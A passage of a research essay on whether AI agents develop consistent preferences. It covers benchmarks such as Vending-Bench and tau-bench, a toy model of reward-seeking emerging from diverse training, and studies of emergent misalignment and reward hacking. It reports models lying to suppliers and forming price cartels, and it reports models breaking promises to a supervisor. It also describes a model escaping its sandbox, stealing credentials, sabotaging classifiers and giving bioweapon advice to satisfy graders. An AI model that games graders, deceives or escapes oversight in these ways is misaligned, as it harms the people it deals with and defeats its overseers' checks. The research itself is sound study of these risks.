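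These surveys count a model that someone tries once a month the same as one they use for all their work. Demirer and colleagues measured how much firms used each model, based on records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. More than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the others had over 90% of their usage on one model. Azure offered few widely used models apart from OpenAI's at the time, so the same firms may have bought Claude or Gemini elsewhere. Still, *One Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar habit among ten people who use several models in daily life. All ten had a main model and turned to others for particular tasks.

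A firm that relies on one model for several kinds of work is most likely to suffer from a mismatch and to have some chance of finding it. The Azure records don't show how many kinds of work each firm's main model does, so a firm with one application would appear as a loyal customer even though it would never use the model in a second context.

Other firms choose the best model for each task. Harvey, which sells AI for legal work, originally used only OpenAI's models. In 2025 it found in its own tests that Gemini was best at drafting and OpenAI's o3 at pre-trial analysis, and it added models from Google and Anthropic.

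Suppose the company with the two-role model did the same. It would then have a coding model that values an engineer's hour at 10 credits everywhere and an advising model that values it at 24 everywhere. Both models are globally coherent, but the company still loses the same 12 credits on every hour it gives up and buys back. Telling both models to value an hour at 15 credits would prevent the loss if they followed the instruction, but replacing either with a more coherent model wouldn't.

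A buyer who does notice such losses may therefore ask for a model that applies whatever rate the buyer sets. This differs from the model having a consistent rate of its own, and it is easier to check.

### Paying for success every time

Buyers have an obvious reason to pay for a model that does the same job properly every time, a simpler kind of consistency. One participant in *One Is Not Enough* used only the most capable model for work, because the time spent fixing a cheaper model's errors outweighed the better model's token cost.

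Tau-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, measures repeated success. The agent deals with a simulated shopper or airline passenger under a written company policy, and it passes if the company's database ends up in the correct state. Pass^k is the chance that the agent passes a task in all of k attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each independent attempt has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Its pass@8, the more familiar measure of the chance of passing at least once in eight attempts, is almost exactly 1.

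Testers average pass^k over tasks, so it also depends on where the failures fall. These three agents all succeed in 90% of their attempts.

| Agent | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | 58% |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, and never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

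A company would usually prefer the third agent because, once it knows which tasks the agent can't do, it can give them to an employee. With the first agent, it has to check everything. The third agent also does better on Rabanser and colleagues' measure of repeatability. Unlike that measure, pass^k gives a score of zero to an agent that always fails.

When tau-bench appeared, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Models have improved greatly since, but they can still fall short of what an employer expects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research organization. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that ranked highest on its general capabilities index.

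Demand for repeated success creates pressure for local coherence, because an agent that refunds a purchase on Monday and refuses an identical request on Tuesday will fail one of the two runs. In tau-bench, however, the trade-offs are set by the policy, so the agent doesn't have to decide how much a customer's goodwill is worth. An agent that passed every retail and airline task would be correctly switching between two sets of rules.

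### A simulated year in business

A test that gives a single score for running a whole business comes closer to measuring trade-offs between roles. In Vending-Bench, a simulation from the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each job is easy, but a run takes more than 20 million tokens. Petersson (2025) reported in *Vending-Bench* that every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and some fell into "meltdown" loops and rarely recovered. The failures had no clear link to when a model's working memory filled up.

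The current version, described on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page, gives the model $500 and runs for one simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end. The balances below, from September 2026, are averages over five or six runs, and several come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

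| Model | Final balance | Cost of running the model for the year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Not stated |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | Not stated |

Andon Labs says the benchmark measures long-term coherence, by which it means staying on course and running the business well. Preference coherence is only part of that. A model with perfectly consistent preferences could still do badly because it haggles poorly. The top models tend to find good prices and keep using their tools at a steady rate all year.

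The final balance puts the model's choices about stock, prices and suppliers on a single scale. An agent that valued a can of soda differently when ordering and when pricing would earn less, but the score may be too noisy to show the loss. If such a mismatch cost $12 a month, it would take $144 off the final balance, and Andon Labs gives GPT-6 Astra's average a margin of $1,074 either way. A developer comparing two models would struggle to detect a $144 difference, let alone trace it to an inconsistent preference.

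The simulation also contains the adversaries that Omohundro expected to make agents rational, but they use the easier methods that Bales described, such as a bait and switch. Something similar happened in 2025, when a version of Claude ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A model learning from such losses would first learn to resist persuasion.

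A long test can also mislead if the model recognizes it. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November 2026. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model knew it was being tested and remembered details from the paper about the benchmark. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a setup and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It also placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices. Its suspicion may have made it cautious, but the ranking alone can't establish that. If it did, the score is weak evidence of how the model would run a shop it believed to be real.

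### Whether longer tasks measure more trade-offs

Fable 5.2 does far better on another test of long work. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often reviewers judged the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

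GPT-6 Astra made more money than any other model on the September leaderboard, but it succeeds about half as often as Fable 5.2 on freelance projects. These two tests of long work rank the two models differently, so long tasks can contain separate niches.

As agents take on longer projects, more of their trade-offs affect a graded result, as defenders of the coherence argument expect. But trade-offs between projects remain ungraded. The Remote Labor Index scores each project separately, and the many activities in Vending-Bench all belong to one small business.

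The other kind involves things the score ignores. When an agent refuses a refund, the final balance includes the money saved but doesn't directly count whether the customer was treated fairly. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 refused refunds, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Selection by final balance would reward these habits if they raised profits and ignore them if they didn't. GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers and still came first, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty, and agents with the same balance could weigh money against honesty very differently.

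### Developers who aim for one character

Developers can also select for traits that no buyer has asked for, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publish the behavior they aim for. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to an actor who may change tone or adopt a persona for a customer but whose underlying values and personality should stay the same. Anthropic also wants Claude to behave consistently whether or not anyone is testing it, and to hold a standard of honesty that rules out even white lies.

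OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on who may change which parts of a model's behavior. Developers and users can adjust many defaults, including style, but some rules are fixed for everyone. On matters with several points of view, OpenAI wants the model to take a consistent approach and use reasoning that would also hold in other contexts.

In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, these developers put some value on consistency even without a bonus for it. They may also have a commercial reason. A company that sells one model under one name in every niche can lose customers in all of them when the model behaves badly in one.

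Andon Labs' simulations partly test whether the training works. In the version where several models run machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Anthropic's newer model, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times, but rejected it every time and never took part.

It was less honest with suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested and been refused. In another, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and claimed that its last distributor had charged the resulting amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Opus 5.5 clearly fell short of the honesty Anthropic wants.

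The suppliers were simulated, but the model's instructions present the business as real, and Anthropic wants the same conduct in tests as elsewhere. This weakens the objection that the model was playing a part in a game and deceived nobody. A stronger objection is that refusing cartels while inventing quotes can be consistent, since a single ranking could treat price-fixing as much worse than bluffing a supplier.

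Even a model that fully met its developer's aims could value an engineer's hour differently for two firms. Anthropic ranks safety and ethics above helpfulness but leaves most of the weighing within those priorities to Claude's judgment, and it wants Claude to respect the legitimate wishes of the business it is working for. If one firm is short of engineers and another is short of credits, Claude should be willing to spend more credits to save an engineer's hour at the first firm.

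## Whether training on many tasks produces one general strategy

Developers who want a model to have the same character in every niche have to train it on many separate tasks with different graders. The model could learn a different habit for each kind of task. Or training could favor one strategy that works on all of them, which would make the model more uniform even if no buyer had asked for that.

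Some evidence suggests that a model need not settle on one strategy for all tasks. In experiments on how RL improves reasoning, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that training can route different problems to different strategies the model learned in pretraining.

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, uses a toy mathematical model to make the clearest argument for a single strategy. The strategy is reward-seeking, which means acting on a belief about what the grader will reward, whatever the task. A reward-seeking coding agent thinks about what the hidden tests probably check, and a reward-seeking adviser thinks about what will earn a high rating.

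Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a reward-seeking model that could hack some tests by writing the expected answers into its code, but doesn't because a grader would probably catch it. A well-known program that steered a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no representation of a grader.

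### A race between two ways of earning reward

In the toy model, each attempt at a task either involves reward-seeking or relies on local skill, meaning habits that earn reward on that task and may not help with others. The expected reward is

p·S + (1 − p)·L,

where p is the probability of reward-seeking, S is the average reward when the model does it, and L is the average reward when it doesn't. Three other terms describe how these numbers change:

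- The skill gap is S − L. If it is positive, reward-seeking earns more.
- Learnability is how fast training changes a skill, or the tendency to seek reward.
- Transfer is how much of a change learned on one task carries over to another. The two skills and the tendency to seek reward can each transfer to a different degree.

Training makes the approach that gets more reward more common. It also improves each skill in proportion to how often the model uses it. Reward-seeking starts out rare, so even if it gets more reward at first, it has to become common before the model's task-specific skills improve enough to match it.

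An invented example shows how the number of tasks can determine whether reward-seeking or local skill wins. Suppose reward-seeking scores full marks (S = 1), local skill scores 0.6, and the model seeks reward in one attempt out of 100. Each round of training halves the skill gap, which is the distance between local skill and full marks, so it shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, then to 0.1. Suppose also that training follows the gradient of the formula above, with p a sigmoid function of one adjustable number. If the model seeks reward in one attempt out of n, then while reward-seeking is rare, each round lowers n by roughly a constant times the skill gap.

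Suppose the constant is 10. With one task, n falls by 4 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. Because the falls keep halving, they can never total more than 8, so reward-seeking levels off at one attempt in 92. By then, local skill earns just as much as reward-seeking.

Suppose there are several tasks like this one, and the tendency to seek reward transfers fully between them while local skills don't transfer at all. Training on ten tasks then lowers n ten times as fast, but each local skill still improves only through practice on its own task.

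| Rounds of training | Skill gap (1 or 10 tasks) | Reward-seeking with 1 task | With 10 tasks | With 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 in 96 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 in 94 | 1 in 40 | Most attempts |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 30 | Most attempts |
| Many | 0 | 1 in 92 | 1 in 20 | Most attempts |

With 20 tasks, the second round would subtract 40 from an n of only 20, so the rule is no longer accurate. By then, reward-seeking has become the model's usual approach, so its local skills get little practice and almost stop improving.

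The tipping point is 100/8 = 12.5, so it takes at least 13 tasks. *Physics of RL* calls this minimum the critical diversity. If the model had initially sought reward in one attempt out of 1,000, the critical diversity would have been about 125. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking also needs more tasks the rarer it is at the start, and the relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

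The result depends on reward-seeking transferring between tasks better than local skills do. If local skills transferred equally well, extra tasks would close the skill gap faster and give reward-seeking little advantage. Reward-seeking can also overtake the local skill without an initial skill gap, even on a single task, if it is learnable enough.

The post also describes less uniform simulations with up to 10,000 tasks, in which starting skills and learnability varied and similar tasks shared more of what the model learned. Reward-seeking still increased with the number of tasks, as long as it had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

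### What the toy model leaves out

*Physics of RL* says that its assumptions may be unrealistic. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, treats the tendency to seek reward as a single number for each task, and adds up the transfer from different tasks. It also assumes that both approaches can eventually reach the same maximum reward, and that getting better at a task through local skill does not improve reward-seeking. The last assumption is hard to believe for programming, because knowing what a test checks is of little use to a model that can't write the code. The post suggests that correcting it would make it easier for reward-seeking to win, since reward-seeking would benefit from everything the model learned.

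A commenter on the post objects that the invented example gives the general strategy no drawback. If thinking about the grader used up time worth 0.1 points per attempt, the skill gap would be 0.3 in the first round, 0.1 in the second and zero in the third. Each task would then take only 4 off n, so reward-seeking would need more than 25 tasks to win. From the fourth round on, local skill would earn more, and training would start to reduce reward-seeking if it was still rare.

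The same commenter suggests that the difficulty of learning skills can also favor reward-seeking, since one skill that works everywhere could be easier to learn than a separate skill for each task. But if reward-seeking only works when the model also has a task-specific skill, the model has to learn both, and might do better to keep improving the task-specific one.

Another commenter doubts that reward-seeking is the easier approach to learn, because motives tied to a particular context may draw attention to the best strategies there. A coding agent that prefers simple programs might discover good ways to organize code sooner than one that keeps guessing what its grader will reward.

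Reward-seeking transfers widely, but so does arithmetic, as the commenter on costs points out. The toy model therefore supports many kinds of general strategy, including harmless ones such as checking one's work. An AI system could check its work on every task and still value an engineer's hour at 10 credits when coding and 24 when advising.

A model can earn high reward without any general strategy. In the extreme case, it could memorize the best action for every training task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls a looser version of this a kludge, a collection of narrower motivations that together produce the rewarded behavior. If a kludge scores as well as a single goal, the scores can't determine which one a model will learn. Redwood Research suggests a single goal might have an advantage because training reinforces it in more situations, which is the effect the toy model describes.

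### Measuring the pressure on a trait

To find out whether real training works this way, researchers need to measure what makes a trait more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research use it to break down a change in how often a model shows a trait into the training pressures behind it, and to measure those pressures. They verified the framework on several models and RL pipelines.

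Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, developed a separate formalism that leads to the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a trait. In its simplest form, for training that makes each kind of attempt more or less common in proportion to its reward,

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

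The covariance is positive when attempts with the trait receive more reward than attempts without it. A trait that happens to accompany success will therefore spread even if the grader doesn't reward the trait itself. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. In language models trained with a common RL algorithm, their estimates closely tracked the changes they measured.

Hitchhiking could produce the mismatch in the two-role model. Suppose half of the model's coding attempts save credits and the other half save engineers' time. The attempts that save credits pass 72% of the time, perhaps because they are shorter and contain fewer mistakes, and the others pass 48% of the time. The covariance between saving credits and reward is 0.06 and the average reward is 0.6, so one round raises the share of attempts that save credits by 0.06/0.6, from 50% to 60%. If the pass rates are reversed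 for advice, that share falls to 40% there. The model now tends to save credits when coding and engineers' time when advising, although neither grader scored that trade-off.

If training rewards conflicting behavior in coding and advising, transfer between the two roles would partly cancel what the model learns in each. But a model that can tell the roles apart can learn both behaviors. The Price equation needs the covariance between a trait and fitness as an input, so it is more useful for explaining why a trait spread in one training run than for predicting which traits will spread in the next.

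Trait Selection Decomposition leads to the general prediction that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training should favor strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Holding computing power fixed matters because adding tasks usually also adds training. In the earlier example, 20 tasks received 20 times as much training as one.

The same example can show why task variety might matter even when the total number of rounds is fixed. The developer could run all 20 rounds on one task or divide them among several.

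| How the developer spends 20 rounds | Reward-seeking afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 task, 20 rounds | 1 attempt in 92 |
| 4 tasks, 5 rounds each | 1 attempt in 69 |
| 20 tasks, 1 round each | 1 attempt in 20 |

Dividing the budget among more tasks gives each local skill less practice, so the skill gap stays wide and each round reinforces reward-seeking more. If real training works like this, developers who train on a broader range of tasks will get more general strategies without trying to.

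### Versions of o3 from one training run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for reward-seeking in several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from an RL run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that shares the developers' aims behave identically, so scores can't distinguish them. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of fictional documents. In one set, the grader rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) and another authority preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed these preferences. The other authority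 was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation.

Both copies then wrote code. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as the rate of list comprehensions in the copy that believes the grader likes them, minus the rate in the copy that believes the grader dislikes them. The gap would be 100 points for a model that always obeyed the grader and −100 for one that always sided with the other authority. Subtracting one rate from the other matters because documents about list comprehensions might lead a model to write more of them regardless of who was said to like them.

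The researchers tested three features of coding style in 14 coding evaluations. On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' behavior changed much less over the run. Training had increased deference to the grader in particular, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

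The effect was larger in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

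The two sets of documents had asymmetrical effects. Learning that the grader rewards completing the task barely changed how often the late checkpoint broke its promise. Both sets made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, possibly because they drew its attention to honesty. The growth in the gap is therefore better evidence than any single rate.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided most strongly with the authority it was trained to please. Redwood Research had trained another version of the same model to reward-hack. Its gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A weaker reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

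Fixed habits can't easily explain the o3 results, because a habit of writing ordinary loops wouldn't disappear when the model learned something new about its grader. A reward-seeker would apply the new information at once. But most of the tests involve programming, so the strategy could be general across coding tasks and still be absent when the model gives advice. The study also followed one training run without varying the number of tasks, so it shows reward-seeking increasing with more training but doesn't test whether a greater variety of tasks produces a general strategy.

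### Why Olmo 3 may be different

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from before and after RL. It did not appear. This was one person's project during a course, but vigji published the code, the training documents and all the results, so others can look for mistakes.

One possible explanation is that o3's training was longer or more varied. In the toy model, training on too few tasks keeps reward-seeking rare no matter how long training lasts, while training on somewhat more tasks makes it dominant. Two models could therefore differ greatly in reward-seeking even if their training differed only moderately.

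They may also have had different tendencies when RL began. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes rich-get-richer dynamics, in which the strategies a model tries first can influence what it finally learns. If Olmo rarely reasoned about graders when RL began, training had little reward-seeking to reinforce.

Other evidence complicates this second explanation, because Olmo does recognize tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model mentions being evaluated. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose during training on example answers, collapsed during training on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again during RL. A later version of the 32-billion-parameter model, which differed only in about three more weeks of RL, mentioned being evaluated roughly twice as often. RL evidently made Olmo more aware of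 tests, but a model can recognize a test and still do what the user asked.

The fictional documents may also have changed Olmo's beliefs less than o3's. A model that doesn't believe what it has read about the grader will have a small grader gap even if it cares a lot about reward. A model that does believe it can still hide that it is aiming for reward. Højmark and colleagues found that some models sided with users or OpenAI's leadership because they recognized the test and thought graders would reward that choice.

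Whatever the reason, the Olmo result makes it harder to argue that RL automatically produces reward-seeking. Meinke, who worked on both the o3 study and Trait Selection Decomposition, wrote in December 2026 that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. That may be true of the leading commercial models, which have the most extensive training. The o3 study is strong evidence about one of these models before its safety training.

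### One aim with many exchange rates

Suppose the company's two-role model became a perfect reward-seeker. If its coding grader and the managers rewarded different trade-offs, it would keep both exchange rates, because each earns the most reward in the role where it applies. It would still lose the company credits, even though it had a single aim.

This model is globally coherent if the outcomes are amounts of reward, but not if they are hours and credits, which are what the company cares about. Even if both graders valued an hour at 15 credits, the model's rates in the two roles would match only as long as the graders agreed. If the company changed one grader to 20, the model would change its rate only in that role.

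Even the model's single aim is less definite than it sounds, because several aims would earn about the same reward in training. Redwood Research calls them fitness-seeking and describes three main types. One type wants reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another wants only the return on its current action, which is the sum of later rewards with more distant ones counting for less:

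Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The remaining type wants influence over how AI is used after training, and would give up reward to get it.

Suppose an agent can have 2 points now or 3 points one step later, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The discounted return is 2 for taking the points now and 1.5 for waiting, so an agent that aims for the highest return takes the 2 points. An agent that aims for the highest undiscounted total waits for the 3. Developers usually give language models a single reward at the end of an episode, and Redwood Research points out that the two aims then lead to the same behavior. Such training can't determine which option the model would choose in the example.

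Copies of a model can also have different goals when they run in different episodes. If a developer used a model that seeks reward on the current episode to monitor another copy of itself, Redwood Research expects that the monitor would probably report the copy's misbehavior, since reporting would earn the monitor its own reward. The copies have the same weights and strategy, but each seeks reward on its own episode. This may be an advantage for safety, because it makes the copies less likely to collude. But it limits the model's global coherence, since the model has no way to weigh reward on one episode against reward on another.

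A reward-seeker's aim may not rank its options when there is no apparent grader. Højmark and colleagues note that the approval it has been pursuing is then undefined. The model might act as though it were still in training, or imagine what a good grader would want. Otherwise its choices must depend on something else, such as habits from pretraining or from a similar task. Its answer to a forced choice between an hour and 15 credits might then not reflect a settled preference.

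Meinke expects reward-seeking models to misbehave when they predict that graders are absent or easy to fool. He cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while pursuing high reward. Training had surely not rewarded that particular act, so he attributes it to a general pursuit of reward. One incident can't show how often that pursuit drives a model's behavior outside graded tasks.

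Reward-seeking can vary with context. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat, but reason about graders on agentic tasks that resemble its training. *Puria's Shortform* (2026) similarly suggests that models follow automated graders to the letter but try harder to work out what people intend when people judge them. This separation depends on the model being able to tell the two situations apart.

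Puria describes what might happen if developers tried to discourage reward-seeking by removing general information about graders from the training data. The model would learn to satisfy the letter of its instructions, because training would still reward that. But with a weaker idea of what an automated grader is, it might also apply the habit to work that people judge. Puria doesn't consider this the most likely outcome. If it happened, the model would behave more consistently across contexts and be worse at doing what people meant.

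## Whether habits rewarded in one domain spread to others

The measured-performance argument depends on the habits that coding graders reward staying in coding. It would therefore also fail in Puria's scenario, where a habit learned from automated graders spreads to work that people judge. A model that carried its coding habits into its advice might use the same exchange rate in both roles, even though the two were never compared in scoring. Researchers have tested for this kind of spread mostly with bad behavior, which is easy to recognize in a new setting.

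### Insecure code and cheating on tests

Jan Betley and colleagues began this line of research in 2025 with *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned language models on examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code, although the user hadn't asked for insecure code and wasn't warned about it. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell to 47.4%. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to worse behavior elsewhere.

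*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Betley and colleagues did not find it in two control groups, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Insecure code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the spread, which seemed to depend on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

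Those models learned by imitating examples, but the measured-performance argument is about reward. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a closer case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by RL in some of Anthropic's real coding environments. Anthropic's summary, quoted in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, reports that at the exact point where the model learned to cheat, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research. Classifiers it sabotaged were only 65% as effective as the baselines.

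In one version of the experiment, the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the habit spread much less. Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties 'Reward Hacking' to Broad Misalignment* reports that misalignment fell by roughly 75–90%.

Results on other models are mixed. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce the experiment with open models, because outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training or Claude's weights. The Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models reliably learned to cheat on programming problems, but the wider misalignment appeared inconsistently. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that no RL run its researchers could feasibly study led to high rates of reward hacking, so they switched to fine-tuning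 models on some exploits and testing them on others.

### Good behavior learned from health conversations

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that good behavior can spread too. They wrote realistic conversations in 12 domains, such as law and engineering, to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. One OpenAI model was trained with 5% of its RL on these conversations and 95% on standard tasks. The baseline model was trained with the same amount of computing power on standard tasks alone.

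The first model did better on 44 of 53 alignment and health tests that other people had built for other purposes. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The model improved significantly on 30 tests and declined significantly on three, in the statistical sense.

Overlap between the training conversations and the tests could explain some of this, so the researchers trained another model using only health conversations for the 5%. On subjects other than health, it beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, with an average gain of 11.3 points. The table shows results for four of these tests, scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for better behavior.

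| Test | Baseline | Trained on health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Betley and colleagues' misalignment test | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance, but the other three are significant. A model trained to be honest about medicine cheated less at programming. In the other direction, a model whose training conversations excluded health and science improved on health tests.

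A further control shows that the rewards mattered more than the conversations. The researchers trained a model on the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. It didn't significantly beat the baseline on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits beat it on seven.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to replicate the study in December with open models and their own synthetic conversations, because OpenAI had not released its data. They trained for only 100 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts, or 51,200 attempts in all. The replication worked on GPT-OSS-20B, which improved in domains it hadn't trained on and on separate alignment benchmarks, and resisted instructions to play a harmful character better than before.

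The results were much weaker on Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible, but the spread may also depend on something particular to OpenAI's models, since GPT-OSS-20B is one of them. Replications on more model families could help distinguish between these explanations.

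Earlier training can also limit how far a later habit spreads. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one that had been through beneficial-trait RL and a copy from before RL. Their scores on HealthBench, a medical test, fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35. On three broader tests, the average fall was about 0.10 for the model with beneficial-trait RL and 0.36 for the other. Because the comparison model had received no RL at all, ordinary RL might have limited the spread just as much.

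### Behavior that needs a trigger

A test can miss a habit that appears only in other contexts. Dubiński and colleagues retested models that had seemed free of emergent misalignment, using questions with added details that resembled the training data.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip," 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When they added the maritime industry to a question about making a quick buck, the rate rose from zero to 4.3%.

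They also mixed Betley and colleagues' insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Then they asked the usual questions, which were unrelated to programming, with and without an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, usual questions | With the Python template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
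| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Further training on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations didn't remove the misalignment that the models had learned from insecure code. They passed the standard test but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained programming cues.

The new tests also change how we should read one of the original controls, because GPT-4.1 models trained on "educational" insecure code do show emergent misalignment if the question mentions an educational purpose. Inoculation prompts also stop the misalignment on standard tests, but a system prompt of similar form can bring it back, even one that is innocent or means the opposite. Misalignment rates were generally lower, but not zero, when models learned from answers they had written themselves or from examples that included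 reasoning.

The Decoder reports that after standard training on human feedback, MacDiarmid and colleagues' model seemed aligned in chat but remained misaligned in programming. The change in behavior was limited to conversations like those the feedback covered.

Later, in a larger experiment, Anthropic trained an Opus-sized model, Hacker-Opus, in 80 production environments that the company knew were open to reward hacking. The model's behavior went well beyond what it had practiced. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made such attacks. Hacker-Opus also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

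However, Hacker-Opus seemed aligned in tests that had no clear grader or offered no misaligned way to earn a high score. The researchers found no sign that it sought to preserve itself or sabotage research. Its misaligned behavior spread to new subjects, but only in tasks that appeared to have a grader, so the word "domain" can be misleading here.

A boundary like this can hide a problem from the developer. In its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

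The experiments with mixed data are probably a better guide to commercial training than the original experiment. Developers rarely train a model only on insecure code, and any bad examples they miss will be mixed with many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues expect that such a mixture may produce behavior that depends on cues. An exchange rate could come to depend on cues in the same way, so that a model saves credits whenever the work looks like code.

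### Preferences that no reward had shaped

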